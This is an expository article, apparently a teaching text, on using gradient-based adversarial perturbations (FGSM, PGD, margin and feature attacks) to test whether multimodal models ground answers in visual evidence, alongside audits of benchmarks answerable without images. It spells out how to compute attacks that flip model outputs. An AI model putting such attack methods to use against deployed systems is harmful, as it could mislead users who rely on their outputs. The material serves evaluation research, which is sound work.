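# Adversarial image and video perturbations as a test of visual grounding in multimodal models

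## Background: how a model can be right without looking

A multimodal model takes images, video or sound together with text and answers in text. Its answer has visual grounding, or grounding, when it is based on the part of the image or video that justifies it. High accuracy does not establish grounding, because a model can often get the answer from the wording of the question or the setting of the picture. One test of grounding is to use the model's gradients to compute the change to the input that most increases the model's error, and then study the effect on the answer. Researchers first used such changes, called adversarial perturbations, on image classifiers, mostly to find out how easily a network fails. Using them to study grounding takes more care and some knowledge of how multimodal models turn pixels into words.

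### From pixels to word probabilities

Most current multimodal models have three parts. A vision encoder, usually pretrained on images, turns the picture into a sequence of vectors. A small connecting network converts those vectors into the format the language model uses, and the language model processes them along with the question. Qwen (2025) built its Qwen3-VL models this way, with a connecting network that compresses each two-by-two block of image features into one.

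The encoder first cuts the image into square patches. Brown, Hoang and colleagues (2026), in *Unbundling Multimodal Vision Encoding*, trained a series of models from scratch on images of 224 by 224 pixels with patches of 14 by 14. Each image has 16 rows of 16 patches, so the language model receives 256 visual tokens. (A token is the unit a language model works on. In text it is a word or piece of a word, and here it is a vector for one patch.) Doubling the side of the image to 448 pixels gives 1,024 tokens. The visual tokens come before the text, so the computation for each text token can use the image as well as any earlier text.

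Some models have no encoder. Google DeepMind's *Gemma 4 Technical Report* (2026) describes a family in which most sizes have one, with a cap of between 70 and 1,120 visual tokens per image, while the 12-billion-parameter version maps raw patches into the language model with a single matrix multiplication. This difference matters little for a perturbation test. In both designs, every operation from the pixels to the answer is differentiable, so anyone who has the weights can calculate how a slight change in any pixel affects the output.

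That output is a probability for every possible next token. As Vo (2026), in *From Pixels to Prompts*, sets out, a language model builds up the probability of a whole text by multiplying these together. With an image $x$, a question $q$ and an answer $y$ made of tokens $y_1, \dots, y_n$, the product is

$$p(y \mid x, q) = \prod_{i=1}^{n} p(y_i \mid x, q, y_1, \dots, y_{i-1}).$$

For an answer of one token there is only one factor.

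### The green banana

Suppose a model is shown a picture of a green banana on a kitchen table and asked, "What color is the banana?" The correct answer is "green", and the evidence, meaning the part of the image that justifies that answer, is the peel. The model's answer is grounded if it depends on the pixels of the peel.

*RUBi* (Cadene, Dancette and colleagues, 2019) uses the colour of bananas to explain how a model can answer correctly without looking at the image. Most bananas in the training data are yellow, so a model can learn to link the words "what", "color" and "bananas" to the answer "yellow", which is much easier than finding the banana and judging its colour. In this example, "yellow" is the language prior, the answer that is likely given the text alone. A model that follows this prior will be wrong about a green banana but right about every yellow one, so a test set needs more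 than pictures of yellow bananas to distinguish it from a model that looks at the image.

Cadene and colleagues reported that a model trained on questions alone, with no images, correctly answered about 44% of VQA v2, then a standard test of questions about pictures. *Don't Just Assume; Look and Answer* (2017) describes models that replied "2" to "how many" questions almost regardless of what there was to count, and "white" to questions about colour, "to the point of ignoring the image". VQA v2 was itself an attempt to stop models from answering without using the image. For *Making the V in VQA Matter* (2016), the researchers collected a second, similar image for each question, chosen so that the answer would differ. Every model they tried did significantly worse on this balanced set, but a text-only model could still answer about 44% of it correctly.

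Images can also contain spurious cues, which are features that accompany the correct answer in the training data without justifying it. For example, a banana's curved outline is associated with "yellow", but it does not show that this particular banana is yellow. A blank image removes both the outline and the peel, leaving only the language prior. A test that only checks for guessing from text will therefore miss a model that recognises the shape and supplies the usual colour.

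There is good evidence that vision encoders carry information that could lead to such a mistake. In *Canonical Color as a Lens into Concept Decodability in Vision Encoders*, Chen, Frank and Kementchedjhieva (2026) collected images of 708 kinds of object with a typical colour, removed the colour, evened out the brightness, and trained a linear classifier to predict the typical colour from the encoder's internal vectors. They tested the classifier on kinds of object that were not in its training data. With the largest encoder in one family, it chose correctly among ten colours 48% of the time, against about 14% for always choosing the most common one. So the encoder's vectors for a grey banana already contain some information about the colour yellow before the language model processes them. The experiment does not show whether a model's final answers depend on this information.

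A recent model would probably get the green banana right. In *Pixels Versus Priors*, Golovanevsky, Rudman and colleagues (2025) recoloured 575 familiar objects, turning strawberries blue, for example, and asked three models "What color is this?" All three were right more than 80% of the time, at most about four points below their scores on the normal pictures. But the recoloured pictures reduced accuracy to between 38% and 47% on questions about an object's usual colour, such as "What color are most strawberries?" The banana is therefore a teaching example, and models often follow the image rather than their prior knowledge when the colour fills a large, plain area.

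Models follow the image over their prior knowledge much less often when the evidence is a detail of a familiar thing. *CounterCount* (Alzahrani, Bin Hemid and colleagues, 2026) contains 554 pairs of pictures in which the second shows an unusual number of some part, such as a rabbit with four ears. Sixteen models, among them GPT-5.6 Luna and Sonnet 5, averaged 91.6% accuracy on the normal pictures and 49.5% on the altered ones. People scored 98.9% and 97.5%. In 77% of the models' errors on the altered pictures, they gave the usual count, which is hard to explain by poor counting alone. Replacing "parrot" with "animal" in the question made almost no difference, so the prior seems to come mainly from recognising the animal in the image.

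An image's background can also prompt a model to answer from memory instead of looking at the object. *Vision Language Models are Biased* (Vo, Dang and colleagues, 2025) tested five models on altered versions of well-known things, including shoe logos with an extra stripe. The models answered every control question about the unaltered versions correctly, but averaged 17% on counting questions about the altered ones. Masking out the background raised accuracy on the altered versions by 21 points. Text in the image also had some effect, as adding the subject's name lowered accuracy by two to six points.

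### The loss, and how it responds to each pixel

Training and perturbation both work on a single number, the loss. For a question with a known correct answer it is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to that answer:

$$L(x) = -\ln p(y \mid x, q).$$

The loss is zero when the model is certain of the correct answer and grows as the probability it gives that answer falls. In an example from Cadene and colleagues, a model that gives "yellow" a probability of 0.8 for a yellow banana has a loss of 0.22. In their example of a green banana, the loss is 0.69, which corresponds to a probability of 0.5 for "green". A probability of 0.01 would give a loss of 4.6. For answers of several tokens, the logarithm turns the product above into a sum with one term per token.

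The way the loss is computed also helps language priors survive training. Brown and colleagues, following common practice, computed it on the text tokens only, so predicting the right word lowers it whether or not the model used the image. Suppose 95% of the bananas in the training data are yellow and the rest are green. A model that ignores the pictures and gives "yellow" a probability of 0.95 has an average loss of about 0.2 on questions about a banana's color. Learning to inspect the peel can reduce that loss by at most 0.2, which is little compared with the reduction available from everything else the model still has to learn.

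Training lowers the loss by adjusting the model's weights. A tester can instead keep the weights fixed and measure how the loss changes with the image. An image of 224 by 224 pixels with three colour channels consists of 150,528 numbers. The gradient of the loss with respect to the input has one entry for each number, and the entry $g_i$ is the rate at which the loss changes as the value $x_i$ increases. Brightening that channel of that pixel makes the correct answer less probable if $g_i$ is positive, and darkening it does so if $g_i$ is negative. Backpropagation, which is also used in training, computes the whole gradient in one backward pass through the model.

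With the list in hand, the search for the most damaging small change becomes simple. For a small perturbation $\delta$,

$$L(x + \delta) \approx L(x) + \sum_i g_i \delta_i.$$

The budget $\varepsilon$ is the largest change allowed to any single value. The sum is greatest when every value moves by the full $\varepsilon$, up where its gradient entry $g_i$ is positive and down where it is negative. The loss then rises by about $\varepsilon \sum_i |g_i|$.

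Some invented figures show how large this effect can be. Let pixel values run from 0 to 1, let $\varepsilon$ be 1/255 (one step in an ordinary 8-bit image), and let every gradient entry have a size of 0.002. Changing each value adds less than a hundred-thousandth to the loss, but changing all 150,528 adds about 1.18. If the model initially gave "green" a probability of 50%, its loss would rise from 0.69 to 1.87 and that probability would drop to about 15%. Random changes of the same size would mostly cancel, typically moving the loss by about 0.003. Nobody could see either change, and the banana would still be green, so "green" would remain the correct answer.

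The approximation holds only close to the original picture. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) relies on it for a single step, while projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many small steps and recomputes the gradient after each. Testers can also use the gradient to make an evidence mask, which marks the regions to black out, blur or replace.

### Two lines of research

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, introduced the term "adversarial examples". They searched for the smallest change to an image that would make a classifier assign it to a chosen class, and for every image they tried, they found a change that was hard to see. AlexNet, then a leading image classifier, labelled every picture in one column of altered images "ostrich". Many of the altered images also fooled networks that had other designs or were trained on entirely separate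 data, so the flaw was not specific to one training run. Random noise was much less effective than these optimised changes. Networks still classified handwritten digits correctly 51% of the time under noise so heavy that the digits were hardly readable, while far fainter optimised changes reduced accuracy to zero. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, gave the explanation that the arithmetic above relies on. Networks behave almost linearly over short distances, so when an input has very many dimensions, many tiny changes to it add up to a large one. They compared such classifiers to a Potemkin village, convincing on natural images but exposed as a façade on other inputs.

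The other line of research began with models that failed on ordinary pictures. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) grouped many of these failures under the term "shortcut", meaning a decision rule that does well on standard tests but fails under more demanding conditions. One network recognised cows on grass but missed them on a beach. Another appeared to detect pneumonia in X-rays, but it had learned to identify the hospital, in part from a metal token visible on the scan, and used how common pneumonia was there to make its predictions. The paper also described a network trained to distinguish stars from moons, using images in which the stars were always at the top right or bottom left and the moons in the other two corners. The network scored well on new images with the same arrangement but did no better than chance once the positions changed.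 Shape, position and the number of white pixels could each solve the original task, so no test drawn from the same distribution could have revealed which one the network used.

### Being fooled and not using the evidence

It is easy to confuse these two lines of work, but they concern different questions: whether a small change to the picture can make the model answer wrongly, and whether the model used the evidence when it answered.

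A model could ignore the image $x$ and answer "yellow" whenever the question mentions a banana. Its output probabilities would not depend on $x$, so every entry of the input gradient would be zero and no perturbation of any size would change them. The model would be perfectly robust by the usual measure of an attack, even though it has no visual grounding.

Goodfellow and colleagues trained a logistic regression, a very simple classifier, to tell handwritten 3s from 7s. It had no text to guess from, so it achieved its 1.6% error rate using the image alone. Perturbing each pixel by up to a quarter of its range raised the error rate to 99%, though a person could still read the digits. The classifier was very easy to fool even though it depended on the image.

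A successful attack on the green banana therefore shows that the answer depends on the pixels somehow, but not that the model had been ignoring the peel. A failed attack is compatible with a model that uses the peel robustly and with one that ignores it. Most published work on attacks does not need to distinguish these cases. Jain, Arık and Thakur (2026), in *Adversarial Attacks on Multimodal Large Language Models*, sort the field by the attacker's goal: wrong outputs, unsafe content, control over the model's behaviour, or corrupted training. None of these goals is to find out where a correct answer came from.

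Showing that the evidence reached the model isn't enough either, because grounding concerns what the answer depends on. Alzahrani and colleagues found that their models' internal activations partly contained the information needed to count correctly, even when the models answered with the usual number. They also found that the models gave less attention to the parts in question when they got the count wrong. In the banana example, the tester can check for grounding by comparing how much the probability of "green" falls after an edit to the peel with how much it falls after an equal edit to the tabletop.

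## Checking first whether the questions need the image

Removing the visual evidence for an answer is a weak test of grounding if the model could have given that answer from the text. Suppose a model asked the color of a yellow banana gives "yellow" a probability of 0.99 with the picture and 0.95 without it. If a tester blacks out the peel and the model falls back on its language prior, the probability falls by only 0.04. Noise can easily hide the difference between that and the zero drop expected from a model that never used the peel. A green banana is a much better test item. The model might give "green" a probability of 0.05 from the text alone and 0.90 with the picture, so falling back on the prior would lower the probability by 0.85. Before computing any gradients, a tester should therefore find the questions whose correct answers the model considers unlikely without the image.

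### Running each question three ways

The tester runs the same model on the same question three times, keeping the wording and answer options fixed. The text-only run omits the image. The blank-image run supplies a blank picture of the usual size, normally solid black, so that the model still receives its usual number of visual tokens. The last run uses the real image. If the text-only and blank-image runs give very different results, the blank picture itself is influencing the answer, and neither run is a clean measure of the language prior.

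In *Accuracy Without Grounding*, Lee (2026) sorted 600 questions from Video-MME, a widely used video benchmark, by whether each of three models answered them correctly with the video and with a black screen. On average, the models got about 31% right only with the video, 30% right both ways, 6% right only with the black screen, and 32% wrong both ways. The questions a model gets right only with the video are the natural ones to use in a perturbation test. Those it gets wrong both ways can't be used to trace a correct answer, because the model didn't give one. Lee describes 70% of the questions as answerable regardless of visual input, but the models got nearly half of those wrong in both conditions.

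These labels depend on the model as well as the question. All three of Lee's models had the same difference between conditions on only 52% of the questions, and all three were right with the video and wrong without it on only 10%. A tester therefore has to run the check on the model that the perturbations will target, rather than reuse a list of "visual" questions from another study.

### Image information gain

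Right and wrong are coarse categories. A picture can make the correct answer far more probable without changing which option comes out on top. Liu, Xiong and colleagues (2025), in *Modality-Balancing Preference Optimization of Large Multimodal Models by Adversarial Negative Mining*, defined a continuous measure, image information gain. For an image $x$, a question $q$, an answer $y$ and a blank image $x_\varnothing$ (all-zero pixels, same dimensions), it is

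$$\mathrm{IIG} = \log p(y \mid q, x) - \log p(y \mid q, x_\varnothing).$$

This is the loss with the blank image minus the loss with the real one. The answer $y$ stays fixed, so the tester can read off its probabilities without having the model generate anything.

For a long answer the logarithms add up over the tokens, which favours long answers. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Grounding Multimodal Reasoning with Evidence-Ablated Negatives*, took the mean log-probability per token instead, written $\ell$ here, and divided the gain by the blank-image loss:

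$$\mathrm{scaled\ IIG} = \frac{\ell(x) - \ell(x_\varnothing)}{-\ell(x_\varnothing) + \eta}.$$

The constant $\eta$ is tiny and only prevents division by zero. Without it, the scaled gain is the fraction of the blank-image loss that the real image removes. It is 1 if the image makes the answer certain, 0 if the image makes no difference, and negative if the image makes the answer less likely. Both papers use the measure to choose training examples.

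Some invented items show how the two versions behave:

| Item | Mean log-probability, real image | Mean log-probability, blank image | Gain | Scaled gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | −0.2 | −1.2 | 1.0 | 0.83 |
| B | −0.2 | −0.3 | 0.1 | 0.33 |
| Yellow banana | −0.01 | −0.05 | 0.04 | 0.80 |
| Hard question | −4.0 | −6.0 | 2.0 | 0.33 |

If the answers are single tokens, the image raises the probability of the correct answer from 30% to 82% for item A and from 74% to 82% for item B. Both versions correctly rank A above B. But the yellow banana scores almost as high as A on the scaled version, because its loss is negligible even without the image and the image removes most of it. The hard question has the largest unscaled gain in the table, but the image only raises the probability of its correct answer from 0.2% to 1.8%, so the model will still get it wrong. For a perturbation test, it makes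 sense to require both a reasonable unscaled gain and a high probability with the real image. The scaled version is more useful for ranking the items that pass.

Averaging the loss over tokens can hide how much the answer depends on the image. Suppose the answer is a sentence of 20 tokens and only "green" depends on the picture. If the image cuts the loss on that word by 2.8 and doesn't change the loss on the others, the mean gain is 0.14. Scoring only the words that answer the question avoids this.

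### What audits of video benchmarks have found

Models can answer many standard questions without the image or video. *Breaking Down Video LLM Benchmarks*, a 2025 examination of several popular test sets, found that the open model PLLaVA-34B answered 37% of Video-MME correctly without the video, compared with the 25% expected from guessing. In later audits, other models have mostly scored between 30% and 45% on the same benchmark without the video.

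Lee's audit tests the broadest set of models, twenty in all, with 2 to 78 billion parameters. It measures each model's Visual Dependency Gap, which is its accuracy with the video minus its accuracy with a black screen. On the 600 Video-MME questions, Qwen2.5-VL-7B scored 63.0% with the video and 33.3% with a black screen, a gap of about 30 points. Nemotron Nano 12B scored 44.0% and 41.5%, a gap of only 2.5 points.

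Accuracy alone can hide how much a model depends on the video. Qwen3-VL-8B and InternVL2-2B scored 51.4% and 51.3% with the video, but 40.7% and 29.5% on black screens, so the video raised the smaller model's score about twice as much. On MVBench, another video benchmark, InternVL2-8B beat two rivals with the video but not on black screens. Lee argues that this also shows accuracy and visual dependence diverging, but it seems to show the opposite. If the three models do equally well on black screens, InternVL2-8B's lead comes from the video, and the most accurate model is also the one that depends on the video most.

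The size of the gap depends a good deal on the kind of question. Questions about attributes such as colour had gaps of around 40 points in the three models that Lee studied most closely. For questions about temporal reasoning, the gap ranged from −3 to 26 points across sixteen open-weight models. A tester who picks a task at random could easily get one where the model barely uses the video.

Korkut, Bravo Sarmiento and colleagues (2026), in *From Accuracy to Visual Dependence*, looked at traffic accidents, where one would expect the footage to be indispensable. They ran four open models of 7 to 8 billion parameters on four benchmarks, with 16 frames per video and then with only the question and options. The averages were:

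| Benchmark | Guessing | Without video | With video |
|---|---|---|---|
| MM-AU | 20.0% | 53.3% | 48.6% |
| VRU-Accident | 25.0% | 46.9% | 62.6% |
| AccidentBench | 25.2% | 30.0% | 33.1% |
| SUTD-TrafficQA | 25.0% | 30.9% | 42.7% |

On MM-AU, the models did better without the video. Every question in that benchmark is "What is the cause of the accident?", and one stock answer is correct 234 times, so a model can pick up a lot from the text. One model's accuracy fell each time it was given more frames (8, then 64, then 256). On VRU-Accident, the video adds almost 16 points, but the models already score 22 points above guessing without it, so the benchmark contains both questions that need the footage and questions that don't. Accuracy on SUTD-TrafficQA is about 20 points lower than on VRU-Accident, but the footage accounts for about two-thirds of the models' gain over guessing, compared with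 about two-fifths on VRU-Accident.

*Video-Oasis* (Lim, Shim and colleagues, 2026) audited 24,416 questions from 14 benchmarks and concluded that 54% were solvable without visual input or temporal context (55% in a later version of the abstract). Models were given six kinds of reduced input: the question and options alone, a transcript of the speech, a series of captions, the middle frame, the frames in random order, and frames matched to the answers one at a time. A question counted as solvable if all three models in any one test got it right. This rule is fairly strict, since three models guessing independently among four options would all be right less than 2% of the time. A different set of models gave a similar result, flagging about half the questions with 90% overlap.

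The 54% includes many questions that models can't answer blind. The test with only the question and options caught 2,751 questions, about 11%. Most of the others in the 54% needed some information from the video, but not its full sequence of frames. For example, a question about the colour of a banana would fail the middle-frame test even if the model used the colour of the peel to answer. That question is a good choice for studying whether the model uses the peel, though a poor one for studying frame order.

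Lim and colleagues checked that their filter does more than pick out hard questions. For 2,945 questions where the relevant part of the video was known, they gave one model that part. Accuracy rose from 35.0% to 50.8% on the questions that had survived the filter and from 78.0% to 80.8% on the rest. The second group had less room to improve, but its errors also fell by a smaller proportion.

*Video-Index* (Song, Xu and colleagues, 2026) is the largest audit so far, covering 115 benchmarks, and it uses much stronger models than earlier audits. It samples up to 300 questions from each benchmark and counts the benchmark as broken if a model with restricted input scores within five points of Gemini 3.5 Flash given 32 frames. Seventeen benchmarks broke when the restricted model saw only the answer options, another 13 when it could also read the question, and five more when it could also learn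 from other items in the benchmark. A model can therefore roughly match Gemini's score on 35 benchmarks without seeing a frame. Some of these broke partly because Gemini itself scored close to chance, which is a different fault from leaking the answer.

Song and colleagues also report that 34% of benchmarks released in 2025 and 2026 broke before any visual input, compared with 19% of older ones. They suggest that language models may find it easier to guess the answers to questions written by language models. This is plausible, but the older group has only 26 benchmarks, five of which broke, so the difference could be due to chance.

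Not every benchmark has the problem. *SuperMemory-VQA* (2026), a set of questions about long first-person recordings, reports 23.8% for Qwen3-8B given only the text, against 25% for guessing, though a stronger model might find cues that Qwen3-8B missed. *RSVideo* (2026), which covers satellite and aerial video, reports 23.5% from text against 20% for guessing, 33.2% with one random frame and about 36.6% with the whole video. Text alone helps little here, but a single frame provides most of the improvement that comes from adding the video.

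### Choosing which questions to keep

*MIRAGE* (2026) proposes a filter called B-Clean, which removes a question if any of the models being compared answers it correctly without the image. This also removes questions that a model guesses correctly by luck. If five models guessed independently on four-option questions, at least one would be right on 76% of them, and B-Clean would discard all of those, even the ones that depend on the image.

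Korkut and colleagues argue against the rule on other grounds. They report that video lowered a held-out model's accuracy by 19.9 points on the MM-AU questions the rule left. But by their own figures, video raised its accuracy by about 8.6 points, since the model scored 23.5% with the video and five points below the 20% guessing level without it. The loss of questions is a real drawback, however, as only 701 of 2,453 were left.

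The paper's alternative is to score each question by how confidently a panel of text-only models answers it correctly, minus how much the video raises the correct answer's probability in a panel of multimodal models. Keeping only the low-scoring questions left 836 on MM-AU. The held-out model did 7.4 points better on these with the video, about the same gain as under the cruder rule. Unlike that rule, the score can keep a question that some model guessed correctly by luck, provided the video clearly helps. But a question can appear to need the video only if the multimodal panel is able to use it, and the paper acknowledges that another panel might give different scores.

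There is little reason to delete questions from a perturbation test. The tester can label each question with its three probabilities and report results separately for low-gain and high-gain items. Editing the evidence is expected to have no effect on low-gain items. If it also has no effect on items where the whole image made a large difference, the model must have been using another part of the image, or the edit missed the evidence.

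Selecting questions by whether models answered them correctly also biases the next measurement. A model used in B-Clean has a blind accuracy of exactly zero on the remaining questions, because the rule removed every question it answered correctly without the image. Some of its failures were bad luck, so rerunning the blind test with the options in a new order gives a fairer figure, which may be quite different. When Song and colleagues tried eight orders with Qwen3-VL-8B, its chosen answer changed on 37% of the items in the median benchmark.

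### What can go wrong with a blank image

A black image is an unusual input for a model trained mostly on ordinary pictures, and it still carries some information. A model asked whether a photograph was taken at night may well answer "yes" when shown a black rectangle. If the right answer is "no", the gain will include the effect of that false evidence. Liu, Chen and colleagues raise a related worry that edits that destroy too much of an image can produce failures unlike anything the model does normally. Repeating the blank run with a grey image and comparing both with the text-only run is an easy precaution. If the gain depends heavily on the shade of the blank, it is a poor measure of the language prior.

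Some models sensibly decline to answer when there is nothing to see. Accuracy scores count these refusals as errors, which makes the model look more dependent on the image than it is. Lee scored missing answers as wrong and did not measure refusals. Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite had the second-largest gap of the twenty models, 31.5 points, partly because it had the lowest score on black screens, 23.7%. That score is close to chance, but a model that sometimes refused and otherwise did better than chance might also get it.

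Refusals distort log-probabilities too. Suppose that with a blank image a model puts 92% of its probability on an apology and 2% on each of four options. The correct option then has a log-probability of −3.9. Dividing by the total for the four options raises its probability to 25% and its log-probability to −1.4. The raw gain would therefore be about 2.5 larger than the normalised gain, only because the model was likely to refuse when the image was blank. Korkut and colleagues normalised over the options in this way. Doing so, and counting refusals separately, is a good default for multiple-choice questions. The méthod can't be applied to open-ended questions, which have no fixed list of options.

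Ignoring the image is only one possible cause of low gain. The text may already settle the question, as with the yellow banana, where the gain could not exceed 0.05 however well the model used the image. Or the question may be too hard for the model even with the image. *Mirage Probes* also describes its label for models that give the same answer with and without an image as a proxy, because the output alone doesn't show what the model relied on when the image was there. The model may have used the image and still reached the same answer.

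High gain is more informative, but it measures the effect of the whole picture. A gain of 2.9 for "green" shows that something in the picture supported the answer. Showing that it was the peel requires an edit to the peel and a matched placebo edit elsewhere.

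## Raising the loss with small pixel changes

Once a tester has questions whose answers depend on the image, the next task is to find the small change to the image that raises the model's loss the most. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, stated this as a constrained maximisation. For pixel values between 0 and 1, the problem is

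$$\max_{\delta}\; L(x+\delta) \quad \text{subject to} \quad |\delta_i| \le \varepsilon \ \text{ and } \ 0 \le x_i + \delta_i \le 1 \ \text{ for every } i.$$

The first condition is the budget, and the second keeps every pixel a valid colour. The question, the answer and the model's weights stay fixed. A deep network's loss is too irregular to solve this problem exactly, so a tester knows only the largest increase that a particular search found, and the true maximum could be higher.

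### From one step to many

The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) of Goodfellow and colleagues solves this problem for the linear approximation of the loss, by moving every pixel value by the full budget in the direction that raises the loss:

$$\delta = \varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(g).$$

For a greyscale image of three pixels with gradient (0.5, −0.2, 0.1) and a budget of 0.1, FGSM changes the pixels by (0.1, −0.1, 0.1), and the linearised loss rises by 0.05 + 0.02 + 0.01 = 0.08. The third pixel changes as much as the first for a fifth of the gain, because the budget limits each pixel separately and leaving one unchanged doesn't allow a larger change to another. If the budget limited the overall (Euclidean) length of the perturbation instead, the best perturbation would be proportional to the gradient. With the same length as before, the changes would be about (0.158, −0.063, 0.032) and the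 gain 0.095. A per-pixel limit therefore spreads the perturbation over the whole picture, including the tabletop, so a tester can't locate the evidence from the perturbation's pattern alone.

For logistic regression, as Goodfellow and colleagues pointed out, FGSM finds the most damaging perturbation exactly. Deep networks are more nonlinear. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) reports that an image and its FGSM version usually lie in different linear regions of the network, and that the network is less linear in the FGSM direction than in a random one. The paper presents this as a refutation of the linear explanation of adversarial examples. In practice, $\varepsilon\sum_i|g_i|$ is a poor estimate of the actual rise in the loss when the step is large. A tester can measure the error by running the model on the perturbed image and comparing the actual rise with the estimate.

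Projected gradient descent (PGD) copes better with the curvature. (Here it climbs the loss, despite the name.) The procedure is:

1. Start from the original image $x$, or add a random number between $-\varepsilon$ and $\varepsilon$ to each pixel value, and clip the result to the range from 0 to 1.
2. Compute the gradient $g$ of the loss at the current image $x^{(t)}$.
3. Move every value by a step size $\alpha$ in the direction that raises the loss: $z = x^{(t)} + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}(g)$.
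4. Project back into the budget. Any $z_i$ above $x_i + \varepsilon$ becomes $x_i + \varepsilon$, and any below $x_i - \varepsilon$ becomes $x_i - \varepsilon$.
5. Clip the values to the range from 0 to 1. The result is $x^{(t+1)}$.
6. Repeat from line 2 for the chosen number of steps, then return the image that had the highest loss along the way.

The projection always refers to the original image, so the total change never exceeds $\varepsilon$ however many steps the search takes.

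Suppose the three pixels start at (0.95, 0.50, 0.30) and the step size is 0.04. With the gradient given above, the first PGD step leads to (0.99, 0.46, 0.34). Suppose the gradient there is (0.4, 0.1, 0.1), so the second entry has changed sign, and the signs then stay the same. The second step gives (1.03, 0.50, 0.38), and clipping lowers the first value to 1. The third step gives (1.04, 0.54, 0.42). Clipping again lowers the first value to 1, and the projection lowers the third to 0.40, the most the budget allows. PGD ends at (1.00, 0.54, 0.40). FGSM would have ended at (1.00, 0.40, 0.40), because it uses only the first gradient and so darkens the second pixel by the full 0.10.

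In their guide to testing defences, *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) warn against relying on FGSM alone, because its inventors never meant it as a strong attack. FGSM is still useful as a quick first check that gradients reach the pixels.

### Which loss to raise

The obvious choice is to raise the loss on the correct answer, $-\ln p(y \mid x, q)$. Liu, Xiong and colleagues did this with 20 PGD steps of 4/255 each, then asked the model the same question about the perturbed image. Raising this loss makes "green" less likely without favouring any replacement, so it suits a test of whether the model falls back on "yellow", "brown" or something else.

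With longer answers, the loss can rise even though the model still answers correctly. If the reference answer is "The banana is green", a search can raise the loss by making "It" more likely than "The" as the first word, and the model may still answer that it is green. Computing the loss on "green" alone, with the earlier words of the answer held fixed, avoids this. But probability can still move from "green" to "lime", which raises the loss without producing an error. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020), in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, call a loss consistent if a higher value always means a stronger attack, and found that many published evaluations used inconsistent losses. A fixed set of answer options removes most of the problem. In every case, the tester has to let the model generate its answer from the perturbed image and check whether that answer is correct,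 because the loss is only a proxy.

A very confident model causes a different difficulty. Let $z_k$ be the score, or logit, that the model gives to token $k$ before converting scores to probabilities. For a one-token answer, the gradient of the loss is

$$\nabla_x L = -(1-p_y)\,\nabla_x z_y + \sum_{k\neq y} p_k\,\nabla_x z_k.$$

As $p_y$ approaches 1, both parts shrink towards zero. FGSM and PGD use only the signs of the gradient's entries, so a small gradient doesn't weaken the attack until the computer rounds entries to exactly zero. *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) reports an image classifier for which almost every entry had been rounded to zero. PGD barely affected its accuracy, but dividing all the logits by a constant, which changes none of the classifier's decisions, made the same attack far more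 effective. Multimodal models often run in bfloat16, a 16-bit number format in which any probability above about 0.998 rounds to 1, so computing the loss in 32 bits is safer.

Raising the margin over a chosen wrong answer $y'$ avoids the problem of vanishing gradients more directly. The margin is

$$M(x) = \ln p(y' \mid x, q) - \ln p(y \mid x, q).$$

For one-token answers it equals $z_{y'} - z_y$, which doesn't flatten out as the model grows confident and is positive exactly when the model scores the wrong answer above the correct one. With "yellow" as the wrong answer, the attack tests how small a change can make the model give the answer its language prior favors. Since the tester chose "yellow", getting that answer isn't by itself evidence that the model relied on its prior. The tester can run the attack again with "purple", and if "yellow" needs a much smaller budget, the model was already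 closer to saying it.

If any wrong answer will do, the tester can use the margin between the correct answer and whichever wrong option currently scores highest. Croce and Hein compared this margin with the correct-answer loss on 43 classifiers trained to resist perturbations. Switching to the margin lowered average accuracy under attack by about 4.5 points. Their own variant divides the margin by the gap between the largest and third-largest logits, so that rescaling the logits has no effect. It did about as well as the plain margin with ordinary PGD and slightly better with their improved search. Carlini and colleagues recommend trying both approaches, because lowering confidence in the right answer and raising confidence in a wrong one can produce different images.

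Both losses contain the question. A feature attack does not. It maximises the distance between the vision encoder's output for the clean image and for the perturbed one,

$$D(\delta) = \lVert f(x+\delta) - f(x) \rVert_2^2.$$

Attacking only the image encoder takes less computation than attacking the whole model. In *Breaking the weakest link to evade vision language models*, Zini, Addad and Kapusta (2026) computed gradients through the encoders of four open models but not through their language models. The encoders held between 1.6% and 18% of each model's parameters. With a perturbation budget of 0.05 (about 13/255), the models' one-sentence descriptions no longer matched the original ones in at least 93% of cases, according to a separate language model that compared them. The attack increases the distance between the encoder's outputs for the clean and altered images. That distance is at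 its minimum, zero, at the clean image, so the gradient there is also zero and the search cannot start from that point. Zini and colleagues therefore added a little random noise first.

A feature attack is a reasonable test of how stable the encoder is, but a poor test of whether an answer depends on the relevant visual evidence. It produces the same perturbed image whether the question is about the colour of the banana or the number of cups beside it. If the attack disrupts the features of the whole scene, the model may get the colour wrong along with everything else, and the error reveals little about its use of the peel. The features can also change a lot without affecting the answer. Pushing them away from the original is much easier than controlling what the model reports. At the same budget, Phi-3.5-Vision's description changed in 93% of cases, but matched a randomly chosen target image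 in only 2% when the attack aimed for it.

### Attacking predicted boxes

Some multimodal models can answer with a location, written as digits. Papers on these models use "visual grounding" to mean finding the object that a phrase describes. This is narrower than whether an answer depends on its evidence, because a model may draw a perfect box around a green banana and still call it yellow.

Gao, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness for Visual Grounding of Multimodal Large Language Models*, attacked MiniGPT-v2, which gives boxes as text. They counted a box as correct if its overlap with the true box was more than half of the total area the two covered. Average accuracy over eight test sets fell from 81% on clean images to 34% when they raised the loss on the text of the correct box, and to 23% when they used a feature attack. They suggest that the feature attack lowered accuracy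 more because it disrupts the visual information directly, while the other attack mainly disturbs the generation of text.

Later work on models that click on screenshots suggests that the trouble lay in the text loss itself. If the correct coordinate is 412, "413" and "912" both contain one wrong digit, but the first is off by 1 and the second by 500. Ran and Zhao (2026), in *MissClick*, therefore built a loss from distances. For a coordinate of $m$ digits, where $p_j(v)$ is the probability of digit $v$ in position $j$, the expected coordinate is

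$$\tilde c = \sum_{j=1}^{m} 10^{\,m-j} \sum_{v=0}^{9} v\, p_j(v).$$

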